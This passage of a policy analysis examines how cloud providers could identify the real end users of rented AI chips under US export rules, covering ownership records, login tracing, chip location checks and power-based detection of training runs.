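It shows little sign of doing so soon. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists highlights of the agency's plans from spring 2025, and the identification proposal isn't among them. One item is called "Cloud Computing Products and Services", but it belongs to a series on supply-chain security that also covers drones and connected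 vehicles, so it is probably a different project. Since the list contains only highlights, the omission doesn't prove that BIS has withdrawn the proposal. The proposal seems dormant for now, and providers have no duty to follow it.

BIS has instead introduced customer checks through its January and November 2026 chip rules, which give much less detail about which records to keep.

### A thousand chips for three months

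Suppose the hypothetical Singapore company leases its 1,000 H200s for ninety days. The cluster is above the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, though it isn't huge. According to Tom's Hardware, an American draft rule that officials withdrew in March 2026 would have treated shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s as relatively modest.

The table shows what each layer might contain and the smallest set of records needed for each aim of monitoring. It assumes eight chips per server, twenty engineers who each log in five times a working day, and one power reading per chip per minute.

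| Layer | Contents in this case | Enforcing chip controls | Detecting large training runs | Investigating a cyber-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Company papers, owners, ultimate parent, lease, bank account paying the rent | Headquarters and ultimate parent | Enough to recognise the customer at other providers | Account holder and payment details |
| Allocation | 125 servers, serial numbers, 90 days, 2.16 million chip-hours | Total TPP (15.8 million) | Type and number of chips, days of use | Who had the attacking server at that minute |
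| Access | About 6,400 logins, with account, network address and time | None | None | Logins around the time of the attack |
| Workload telemetry | About 130 million power readings, plus traffic and utilisation | None | None, unless the lease is large enough to reach the threshold | None to identify the account |

For chip controls, a provider needs only the locations of two headquarters and the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips. It doesn't need the names of individual engineers.

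For large training runs, the provider can start by calculating the most computation the cluster could perform. At 16 bits and theoretical peak speed, 1,000 H200s leased for ninety days would perform about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Using 8-bit numbers would double the peak to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, but at a more realistic 40% efficiency the total would be 6.2 × 10²⁴. Allocation records are therefore enough to show that a training run above the threshold is very unlikely on this lease alone. They would not be enough for 10,000 chips, where telemetry or the customer's cooperation would be needed to tell whether the customer was training one large model or running many smaller jobs. The customer's identity matters because the same customer might also have leased chips from other providers.

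Investigating a cyber-attack requires more records. Suppose someone uses one of the 125 servers to attack a hospital at 3.12 on a Tuesday morning. Allocation records show that the Singapore company had that server, the identity file shows whom to contact, and the access log may show which staff account was logged in and from where. The investigator needs only a few lines of the log, but the provider or tenant can't know in advance which ones, so it has to keep them all.

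### How much do login records add?

Enforcement of the November rule should rely mainly on ownership and allocation records, because a login shows neither of the facts that trigger the rule. Those records are enough whenever the customer is honest about its owners and uses the chips itself. If the Singapore company is an independent business with an engineer in Shenzhen, the login records would wrongly suggest that the rule applies.

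The provider has to collect the right kind of ownership record. The 2024 proposal would have required it to identify individuals who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. A subsidiary of a large, publicly traded Chinese company may have no individual owner with 25%. The provider could have complied by recording a senior executive's name, without learning where the ultimate parent had its headquarters. A provider that reused those forms for the November rule would still lack the location of the parent's headquarters, which is the fact it would most need.

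Ownership records are least useful when a customer tries to deceive the provider. A shell company can present genuine registration papers that name a stand-in as the owner. A company that sublets the cluster may disclose its own owners truthfully, but its papers won't identify the company using the chips. In both cases, regular logins from a Chinese developer's offices would be a useful warning sign.

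Other records could raise the same suspicion. They might show that the tenant has three employees and almost no revenue, or that an unrelated company pays its rent. Login records would add most if the tenant had prepared convincing papers and payments but forgotten to disguise its network addresses. That could happen, but someone careful enough to set up a believable shell company could probably also rent a server in Singapore and connect through it.

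The claim that logins add little is mostly right for chip controls, although logins can expose careless evaders. It is wrong for cyber-attacks, because attackers can open accounts with false names and stolen cards, and the login address may be investigators' best lead. This helps explain why BIS asked for login addresses in 2024, when it was carrying out an order about hacking, and emphasised ownership in 2026, when it was trying to keep computing power from Chinese companies.

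If the Malaysian provider could demand one more record from its tenant, the Singapore company, to comply with the November rule, the tenant's allocation records would be more useful than its access logs. The allocation records would show whether the tenant was using all 1,000 chips itself or had passed 800 of them to someone else.

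## How reliably can a login be traced to the real user?

A provider can usually trace a login to an account, and the account to a tenant, but often no further. To get from a login to the end user, an investigator has to infer a place from the network address, a person from the credential, an employer from the person, and then the company that benefits from the work. The customer can help with every step if it is honest, but it can also hide the end user by making any one step fail.

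### What a network address shows

Some companies sell databases that assign a location to each block of network addresses. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 37,302 observations from 175 countries, using measurement devices and schools whose locations were known. Each database gave the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases, but in Asia 53–61% of the locations were more than 100 km out, depending on the database, compared with 9–20% in Europe. The median error was about 200 km on mobile networks and between 3 and 16 km on fixed lines.

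For export controls, identifying the right country matters more than finding the exact location. A geolocation database might place a login from Shenzhen in Guangzhou or even Hong Kong, but Morrison Foerster points out that American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Such errors make it hard to tell from the database alone which company's office a login came from.

Nabi and colleagues also left out addresses that turned up in more than one place, since these probably belonged to shared gateways or virtual private networks (VPNs). Their 1% rate of wrong countries therefore doesn't measure how often a provider would misplace logins made through them. A VPN passes a user's traffic through another machine, so the website or server receives that machine's address instead of the user's. Many companies send all their employees' traffic through a VPN for security, so a German manufacturer's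 engineers in Shanghai may appear to be in Frankfurt without anyone intending to deceive the provider.

Providers can recognise many commercial VPNs because their servers' addresses become known. Residential proxies are harder to spot. *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026), from the security and technology think tank IST, describes them as intermediaries that route traffic through addresses belonging to internet companies' customers, often ordinary households. Google saw more than 550 threat groups use one such network, Ipidea, in one week of January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. Those were hackers rather than companies renting AI chips, so the number shows that such services are easy to get, but not how many chip tenants use them. A provider that sees a login from a flat in Singapore can't be sure whether it comes from an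 employee working at home or from someone elsewhere using the household's connection.

### Who is behind the account

Providers could stop casual password sharing by requiring every engineer to have a personal account and a physical security key. An engineer could still lend the key to someone or start a job on a colleague's behalf.

Programs start much of the activity on a cluster without a person logging in. They use service accounts, which engineers set up to run jobs, copy data or restart failed runs. The log contains the name of the service account, so the provider has to ask the tenant who created it and why.

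Large companies often run their own login systems. An employee signs in there, and the system sends the provider a signed message confirming that this user may enter. This is good security, because the employer can cut off a departing employee everywhere at once. But the message may contain only a staff number or a job role, so the provider depends on the employer for the name. If the employer has given a staff account to a contractor from another company, the contractor will look like any other employee to the provider.

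A provider that leases whole machines and lets the tenant manage user accounts may not even see the logins. It could require monitoring software on the machines, but many tenants would refuse because the software might expose their data or their models' weights.

Even if the provider overcame all these problems and had a verified name for every login, it wouldn't know whom the work was for. A Singaporean engineer at the hypothetical Singapore company could log in from its office with her own security key and train a model under a contract with a developer in Shenzhen. Stronger authentication wouldn't reveal the contract, because it would only confirm her identity.

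### Tenants that hide their owners or customers

To find out who the work is for, the provider has to investigate the tenant itself. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists warning signs for sellers of AI chips, many of which would also help a provider spot a shell company. They include a virtual office address, almost no online presence, and suspicious differences between the English and other versions of the customer's website. BIS also suggests checking whether the company was founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began.

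Plenty of honest companies have these features. The AI boom began in late 2022, so many real AI start-ups are younger than the controls, and a company with six employees may well use a virtual office. The signs are more informative together, especially when a small, new company wants a very large cluster and can't explain where the money comes from.

Another check compares the customer's declared use with its actual business. Avellar and Grunewald consider this the main tool for verifying end use before a sale. It should work well against a furniture importer that orders a thousand AI chips, but it is much weaker against a shell company that describes itself as an AI developer, because almost any use of the chips would fit that description.

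Tracing owners through several countries takes time even when nobody is lying. In *New BIS Rule Expands Export Restrictions to Entities 50% Owned by Parties*, Skadden lawyers Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) discussed separate restrictions on companies at least half owned by blacklisted parties. They expected the ownership analysis to make compliance more complicated and time-consuming for exporters.

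A provider can ask the tenant to sign a statement about its owners and users, and BIS treats unwillingness to sign as a possible warning sign. But a company set up to deceive the provider would presumably sign. Some companies that refuse may be openly Chinese. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that American export controls apply to them. The firm also warns data centres that a signed statement can't by itself outweigh other evidence of a violation. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty in a case that BIS based on what the company had "reason to know".

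Even a tenant that is open about its owners may use rented chips mainly to serve another company. A model developer in Singapore, for example, might train a model on rented chips, then use the same chips to answer requests from paying customers. If one Chinese company sent 90% of those requests, most of the computing power would arguably be used for that company, although none of its staff would ever log in to the cluster. This might count as indirect access under BIS's November rule, but a company that buys a model's answers has much less control than one that can run its own programs. The chip provider would see only the developer's account and would need the developer's sales records to find the Chinese customer.

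### Five companies in three countries

These gaps accumulate when there are several companies between the chips and the end user. Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre and rents space to a second Malaysian company, which owns 4,000 H200s. A reseller in Singapore leases all 4,000 chips and sublets 1,000 to the Singapore tenant. The tenant has secretly agreed to let a developer in Shenzhen train a model on them, and has created accounts for the developer's engineers.

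| Company | Country | What it can see | What it can't see without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre owner | Malaysia | Chip owner's contract and payments, power use, volume of network traffic, visitors to the building | Reseller, tenant, end user and account names |
| Chip owner | Malaysia | Serial numbers, reseller's contract and payments, faults and repairs | How the reseller divided the chips, and who rented them |
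| Reseller | Singapore | Tenant's company papers and payments, which 1,000 chips it has, logins to the reseller's website | Logins to the machines themselves, and the end user |
| Tenant | Singapore | Its deal with the developer, the accounts it created, logins to the machines | Who at the developer is using each account |
| End user | China | Its engineers, data and finished model | Possibly who owns the chips or the building |

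The payments follow the same pattern. Because the developer pays the tenant, the tenant pays the reseller, and so on, each company's bank statements identify only its immediate customer. The tenant is the only company outside China that knows about the developer, and it has the strongest reason to keep quiet.

The developer has access to 1,000 chips, which is above the legal threshold, so this is the kind of arrangement for which BIS wants to require a licence. But the requirement depends on what the companies know, and both Malaysian companies could truthfully say they had never heard of the developer. Whether that would protect them depends on how hard they had tried to find out who was using the chips.

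BIS suggested in 2025 that sellers ask who the end user is if it isn't the customer, and have customers promise to pass the export rules on to their own customers. A reseller that made this promise would have to put a similar clause in its tenant's contract, but wouldn't have to tell the chip owner who the tenant is. To find out, the chip owner would need a right to see the reseller's customer list. Resellers have a commercial reason to refuse, because the chip owner could use the list to approach their customers directly.

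If the reseller did hand over the list, the chip owner could trace the chips as far as the tenant. It could identify anyone using the chips through the tenant only from the tenant's accounts, bank records or employees. In general, an investigator who relies on companies' own answers cannot trace users past the first company that lies.

### Customers spread over several providers

If a company rents 700 H200s from each of three unrelated providers, and each provider checks only its own records, none of them may notice that the company is using 2,100 in total, even if the records are complete and honest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to monitor computing power, lists splitting rentals like this and switching providers after a refusal as weaknesses of customer checks.

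Egan and Heim proposed that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. That would catch a customer who started small and grew, but only within one provider. To add up use across providers, someone would have to collect every provider's totals and recognise the same customer in each. A company that rents through three subsidiaries with different names would appear as three customers unless the providers had identified its ultimate parent.

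How much this matters for training depends on whether a developer can train a single model on chips in distant places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed training" for runs that one organisation coordinates across several distant sites, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that training over slow internet connections is feasible but costs about three times as much as training in one place. This estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from smaller experiments.

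Distance between data centres therefore makes evasion harder, perhaps much harder, but regulators can't rely on it to keep training runs inside a single data centre.

BIS's definition of linked data centres may cover some of these cases because, according to Morrison Foerster, it includes digital links. If a tenant joined machines at three unrelated providers for one training run, BIS could argue that the tenant had linked the data centres. That would be a strange result for the providers, since each might not know that the other two were involved.

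Splitting usage across providers carries a risk for the evader, because each additional provider might look into the evader's ownership and notice something odd. That helps only if providers check customers below the threshold, since a provider that examines only its largest customers will probably ignore one that has deliberately stayed small.

### Why most alarms could be false

Checking everyone has its own problem because hidden users are probably rare. Suppose providers worldwide have 100,000 customers for AI chips, 50 of whom are covered by the rule but hide their Chinese headquarters or parent company. Suppose also that a screening system using logins, payments and company records flags 80% of the hidden users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented because nobody has published reliable ones.

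The system would flag 40 of the 50 hidden users and miss ten. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 99,950 customers, or about 1,000 people. Only 40 of the roughly 1,040 flags, or one in 26, would be correct.

This happens even though the system is fairly accurate, because there are almost 2,000 honest customers for each hidden user. The calculation is easier to see with odds:

odds that a flag is right = (hidden users ÷ other customers) × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

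= (50 ÷ 99,950) × (0.80 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.04, or 1 to 25.

A flag multiplies the odds that a customer is a hidden user by 80, but those odds start at only about 1 to 2,000. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.04%. That seems unachievable for a system that relies on signs such as logins from China or a recently founded company, because honest customers often show the same signs.

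Checking only very large customers raises the share of checked customers who are hidden users. Suppose only 500 of the 100,000 customers rent enough chips to matter, and that 40 of the 50 hidden users are among them, because a company that goes to the trouble of hiding usually wants a lot of computing power. The table compares the results. Its last column assumes ten times as many false alarms, since large customers often have complicated ownership and staff in many countries.

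| | All customers | 500 largest, 1% false alarms | 500 largest, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | 100,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Hidden users among them | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Hidden users flagged | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Honest customers flagged | About 1,000 | About 5 | 46 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4% | 87% | 41% |

Even with the higher false-alarm rate, about two in five flags would be correct, compared with one in 26 when checking everybody. Providers would find 32 hidden users instead of 40, without checking 99,500 customers.

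The improvement depends on the hidden users being large. If only ten of the 50 were among the 500 biggest customers, the system would flag eight of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, about 62% of the flags would still be right, but the system would miss the other 42 hidden users. Hidden users can fall outside the largest 500 by splitting their capacity across providers, so a size limit works best if someone can add up each customer's use across providers.

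A high share of false alarms can be manageable if flags only lead to questions. At half a day per flag, the 1,040 flags would take 520 working days, a modest amount of work for a whole industry. The harm would be much greater if providers automatically suspended flagged accounts or reported them all to a government, because about 1,000 of those customers would be honest. Many of these would probably be ordinary companies with employees or contractors in China. Half a day of questions might clear most of them, but it might also clear a well-prepared shell company.

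The law firm Morgan Lewis expects compliance to involve many subjective judgments, a lot of them wrong, and notes that data centres are neither police nor banks. It recommends a written procedure for deciding when the evidence amounts to a high probability of a violation. This would make a provider's decisions more consistent, even if some were still wrong, and easier to defend later.

### Why very large users are easier to find

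People who favour monitoring can reply that the customers who matter most are very different from anonymous account holders. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per H200, renting eight for a weekend costs about $1,150, and the customer might pay by credit card without speaking to anyone. A company that leases 10,000 for a year pays about $263 million.

A provider negotiating a large deal will check the customer's accounts, investors and bank guarantees to see whether it can pay. Engineers from both companies will spend weeks discussing storage and network connections, and will keep talking when machines break down. If the customer is a front, its staff have to answer technical questions about work that someone else is doing, or bring in the people doing it. This leaves emails, invoices and witnesses that a small account wouldn't.

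Few companies can supply 10,000 advanced chips in one place, so an investigator has far fewer sellers to question. Rahman argues that data centres for the most advanced training can't be hidden, because satellites and power-grid monitoring would reveal them. That is good evidence for locating buildings, but in a rental the investigator usually knows the building and needs to identify the customer. Rahman also suggests forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers, which are more useful for this purpose. An accountant who traced the $263 million would have a good chance of finding whoever supplied it, even if every login appeared to come from Singapore.

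Repeated reviews also make a hidden user more likely to be found. If one review had only a 30% chance of exposing the user, four independent reviews over a year would have about a 76% chance. But a provider would learn little from rereading the same forged papers every quarter, so the later reviews would need new evidence, such as recent accounts, a visit to the tenant's office or a conversation with its engineers.

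This reply is convincing for clusters of 10,000 chips, but less so near the legal threshold. At the same assumed price, 758 H200s cost about $20 million a year, which would not be unusual spending for a start-up that had recently raised money. They also don't need a large data centre. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers would need roughly one megawatt before cooling. In its 2025 guidance, BIS recommended extra scrutiny for data centres able to run at least ten megawatts of such servers. A tenant could cross the November threshold in a data centre a tenth of that size.

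## Can the chip or the workload reveal what logins do not?

A chip can prove roughly where it is, and the electricity it draws can indicate whether it is training a model. Regulators could collect this evidence without relying on anything the tenant tells them, but it would not show which company the work is for.

### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Each modern AI chip contains a unique secret key for signing messages. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to use that key to locate a chip. A landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number. The chip signs the challenge and sends it back. The server checks that the signature came from that chip and measures how long the reply took. Because the challenge is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

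Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If the reply takes 1 millisecond over fibre, the chip is at most about 100 km away. It is probably closer, because signing takes time and cables rarely run straight. Some radio links are faster than fibre, so a cautious investigator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives a limit of 150 km.

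A landmark server in Kuala Lumpur could check the location of the chips in the hypothetical Malaysian data centre by timing their replies. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply through fibre. A reply in 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 500 km, which rules out China but not Singapore. A reply in 40 milliseconds shows only that it is within 4,000 km, so it could be in Shenzhen or a few streets away on a badly routed connection.

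An operator can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer than it is, because the reply can't travel faster than light. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore uses reply times to limit how far the chip can be from each server that contacts it. Each limit gives a circle on the map around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Indirect routes make the circles larger, so the location is less precise but still correct.

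A location check is unreliable if someone has extracted the chip's key, because a device in Kuala Lumpur could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are on existing chips. It also describes a more private version, in which the chip does the timing itself and signs only a statement that it is in a permitted area. A smuggler could also keep a chip offline, and investigators would not know whether it had been smuggled or had simply broken.

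Location checks can catch a provider that lies about where its chips are, but they can't identify the tenant or the end user. The 1,000 chips in the hypothetical Malaysian lease would pass every location check even while an engineer in Shenzhen was using them.

A provider could also time replies from a user's computer. If a login comes from a Singaporean address but the replies always take much longer than the distance to Singapore explains, the connection may continue to another country. The delay is only a hint, since home networks can be slow, and the method would not work if the user were remotely controlling a computer in Singapore.

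### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary location check already exists for H100s, and Nvidia is developing a version that uses its own servers. They suggest that manufacturers could add the check by updating the chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls them.

Data-centre operators can use Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, to check the health and integrity of their chips. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the service was generally available and free. At the start of December, Nvidia announced that it would make the service compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes the tool as verifying the identity and location of Nvidia products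 for BIS audits.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable.

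Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. In June he proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip to an arms-embargoed country or another destination the department had listed.

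Instead of timed location checks, the department could accept periodic on-site audits, a reliable company's confirmation that it still controls all its chips, or another method that gives enough confidence. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator expecting a periodic audit could move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman wants the law to take effect sooner and notes that the original bill allowed 180 days rather than a year.

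Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in chips. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters of the bill, replies that the bill does not direct the department to require one. Huizenga's amendment contains the same limit, rules out requiring physical changes to chips for location checks, and exempts chips in the United States.

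The amendment would do little about remote access. The department would have to study ways to detect chips that someone had illegally "diverted or accessed", but the security mechanism would only have to detect diversion. The department could also record each exported chip's location and "current end-user". BIS's existing regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. In a rental, the data-centre owner receives the chips and the tenant uses them, so it is unclear which of them the department would record.

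On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the full defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. These are presumably a version of the Chip Security Act, which was being negotiated for inclusion in the bill in November. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had already backed a group of chip measures for the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

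Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The Remote Access Security Act would only authorise the department to do so. If McGuire is right, this provision could affect Chinese companies' rentals more than the defence bill's chip tracking would.

### Telling training from other work

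Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that compute providers should help governments find out how large customers were using their chips. They suggested starting with billing data, because a customer that rents many chips connected by a fast network is more likely to be planning a large training run. Providers could also ask customers to declare their workloads, then compare the declarations with measurements from the machines. To show that such measurements could be informative, they cited a 2022 study that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. The study did not show whether the method would work against someone disguising a workload.

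Training is easier to recognise than many other kinds of computing because it is repetitive. In each step, the chips run examples through the model, work backwards to calculate how its weights should change, and update them. Inference, which means using a model to produce answers, needs only the forward calculation. The backward calculation takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference to process the same amount of text. In a large training run, the chips also exchange results at the same moment, about once a second, and the whole cluster's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Inference does not produce such a regular pattern.

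Researchers tested three ways of detecting this pattern in 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU and trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. Over five rounds they devised 20 families of disguises, and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. This shows how it might perform against a new kind of disguise.

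The chip's software supplies those readings, so an operator who controls the software could falsify them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary training, inference and non-AI work, and 680 of training disguised in four ways.

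In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether a single meter could detect training from a whole data centre's power use. At that scale, the rhythm that training steps create in the power use drifts, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip. They adapted a sonar method that follows a signal as its frequency changes. They had no power data from a real data centre, so they tested the method on simulated data.

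| Experiment | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip's own sensors | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy when the disguise was new to the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, probe on one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated data-centre meter | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected in five minutes | At least 27% detected in five minutes and 87% over a day |

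Gargiulo and Kulp added their extra rule to counter the disguise that had given them the most trouble, so the 98% figure is weaker evidence about disguises that nobody has thought of yet. Rahman and Tajdari's lowest results come from an unusually hard test, in which the evader could study an earlier classifier's internal workings.

Large jobs seem harder to hide than small ones. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, partly because communication between chips provides more clues. But they tested at most eight chips at a time, far fewer than the 758 H200s needed to cross the November threshold.

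Disguising training also makes it less efficient. The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment reduced training speed by 28–69%. Kimpson and colleagues found in small-scale training that their most effective disguise required 93–267% more computing power to reach the same result. If that were also true of large runs, a company that needed $20 million of rented computing power would have to spend about $39–73 million in total to disguise its training.

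False alarms are a problem for continuous monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training work as training. At that rate, a provider that checked a chip every 30 seconds would get about 86 false alarms from 2,880 checks a day. The provider would do better to combine a whole day's evidence, as Kimpson and colleagues did to get a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Combining evidence helps less when an honest customer's work has a regular cycle, because the same mistake will recur all day.

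The position of the meter also matters. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the main job accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, but in the earlier example with five companies, the Shenzhen developer used only 1,000 of the 4,000 chips. A meter for the whole building might miss the developer's training run among the other customers' work, so the owner would need to separately meter the racks it runs on.

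A provider that knows a customer is training a model still would not know whether it needs a licence, since BIS's November rule covers both training and inference. These classifiers also don't distinguish training a language model from training a recommendation system, which a provider would need to do to apply the rule's exemption. They are more useful for detecting large training runs.

Workload data could still expose a tenant's false claim about who uses its chips. Suppose the Singapore company tells its provider that it rents its 1,000 chips to fifty small businesses. If all 1,000 are busy and idle at the same times and exchange data constantly for six weeks, they are almost certainly working on one job. The provider would then have good reason to ask who the customer is, although the measurements would not identify it.

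Classification may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may no longer be clearly separate as developers use more computing power to improve a model's answers after training. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, because a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from the results.

### When hardware hides the work from the provider

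Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity, software or state, can help a government check which chip is replying. Cloud customers use it to check their provider's machines. A company training a valuable model may worry that the provider's staff, or hackers who break into its systems, will copy the model. Confidential computing protects the model and data with hardware that even the machine's owner can't easily see into.

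When a protected machine starts, its hardware records digital fingerprints of its firmware and other important software. The customer sends the machine a random number, which it returns with the fingerprints in a signed report. The customer's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with approved versions. If everything matches, the software sends the key that unlocks the model and data. The hardware then stops the provider's administrators from reading them while the chips are working. Nvidia introduced this feature for AI chips with the H100.

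Confidential computing protects customers but limits what a provider can monitor. The provider can't inspect the protected memory or add a monitoring program to the customer's system without the customer knowing. Nvidia's confidential mode on the H100 also disables detailed performance counters, because they could leak information about the customer's work. The provider can still see the contract, the number of chips and the rental period, and it can measure power use and network traffic from outside the machine.

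This should make little difference to enforcement of the November rule, which depends on ownership and total processing performance. The loss matters more to a government that wants to check a model's training data or safety tests, because that would require access to the customer's code and data.

Signed summaries could restore some of the lost information. A monitoring program inside the protected hardware could read the sensors and report that 1,000 chips had spent six weeks training, without revealing the model or its data. The provider could match the chips' identities to a tenant through its allocation records, but would still have to investigate whether the tenant was working for someone else.

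According to Rahman and Tajdari, the hardware in such a system would have to protect the sensor readings from tampering and sign them so that nobody can substitute readings from an earlier, harmless job. It would also have to verify the monitoring program, or an evader could install one that labels everything as inference. They leave open whether engineers can build such hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest an external probe as another safeguard, but a regulator would need physical access to the machines and probably continuous monitoring on site.

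The summaries' level of detail would matter too. Rahman and Tajdari describe their once-a-second readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no model weights or training data. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical measurements to recover neural networks' designs and weights. A very detailed power recording could therefore help someone steal the model that confidential computing was supposed to protect. A daily label such as "mostly training" would reveal much less, but investigators who doubted it would have no readings to check.

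## How much use goes unseen, and what has enforcement found?

Nobody has a reliable count of the controlled chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Most of this renting was legal until November 2026, and providers did not have to report it. Researchers estimate the number from chip sales, news reports and the few contracts that become public.

### Estimates of what Chinese companies rent

In December the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, estimated that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that ByteDance, the Chinese developer of TikTok, accounts for most of this share. The Center expects ByteDance to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026,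 but thinks the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000.

If ByteDance made up the whole American share, these figures would put China's total remote access at roughly 460,000 Blackwell-equivalents (60,000 ÷ 0.13), with 400,000 of them outside the United States. The implied total is somewhat higher because ByteDance is not the only Chinese customer in the United States.

The 13% figure is very uncertain. Assuming 400,000 chips elsewhere abroad, the American data centres that BIS left out of its November rule would account for about 2% of all Chinese remote use if ByteDance rented 10,000 chips there, and 33% if it rented 200,000.

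Researchers have estimated chip smuggling to China more precisely than ByteDance's legal rentals in the United States. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The top of that range is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with 20 times for ByteDance's rentals. Part of the difference is statistical, since an estimate for a whole country averages over many smugglers. Smuggling also leads to indictments and investigative reports, which Epoch AI used as evidence, while a lawful lease may leave no public trace.

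One Blackwell chip has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so 460,000 of them would equal almost 1.2 million H100s. The comparison is rough because the smuggling estimate ends a year earlier, but Chinese companies probably get at least as much computing power from renting chips as from smuggling them.

### How researchers build the figures

One method is subtraction. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents, based on sales and disclosures for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips. Removing chips sold to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services leaves about 16 million. Also removing the chips that cloud companies have set aside for leading American AI labs leaves about 11 million. That remainder includes China's rentals and those of many other customers.

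ByteDance's 60,000 Blackwells would be about 1.4% of the remainder. A 5% error in the original 20 million would be a million H100-equivalents, twice the top of the Center's range for ByteDance. Subtraction can therefore set an upper limit on what China rents but can't identify one customer's use.

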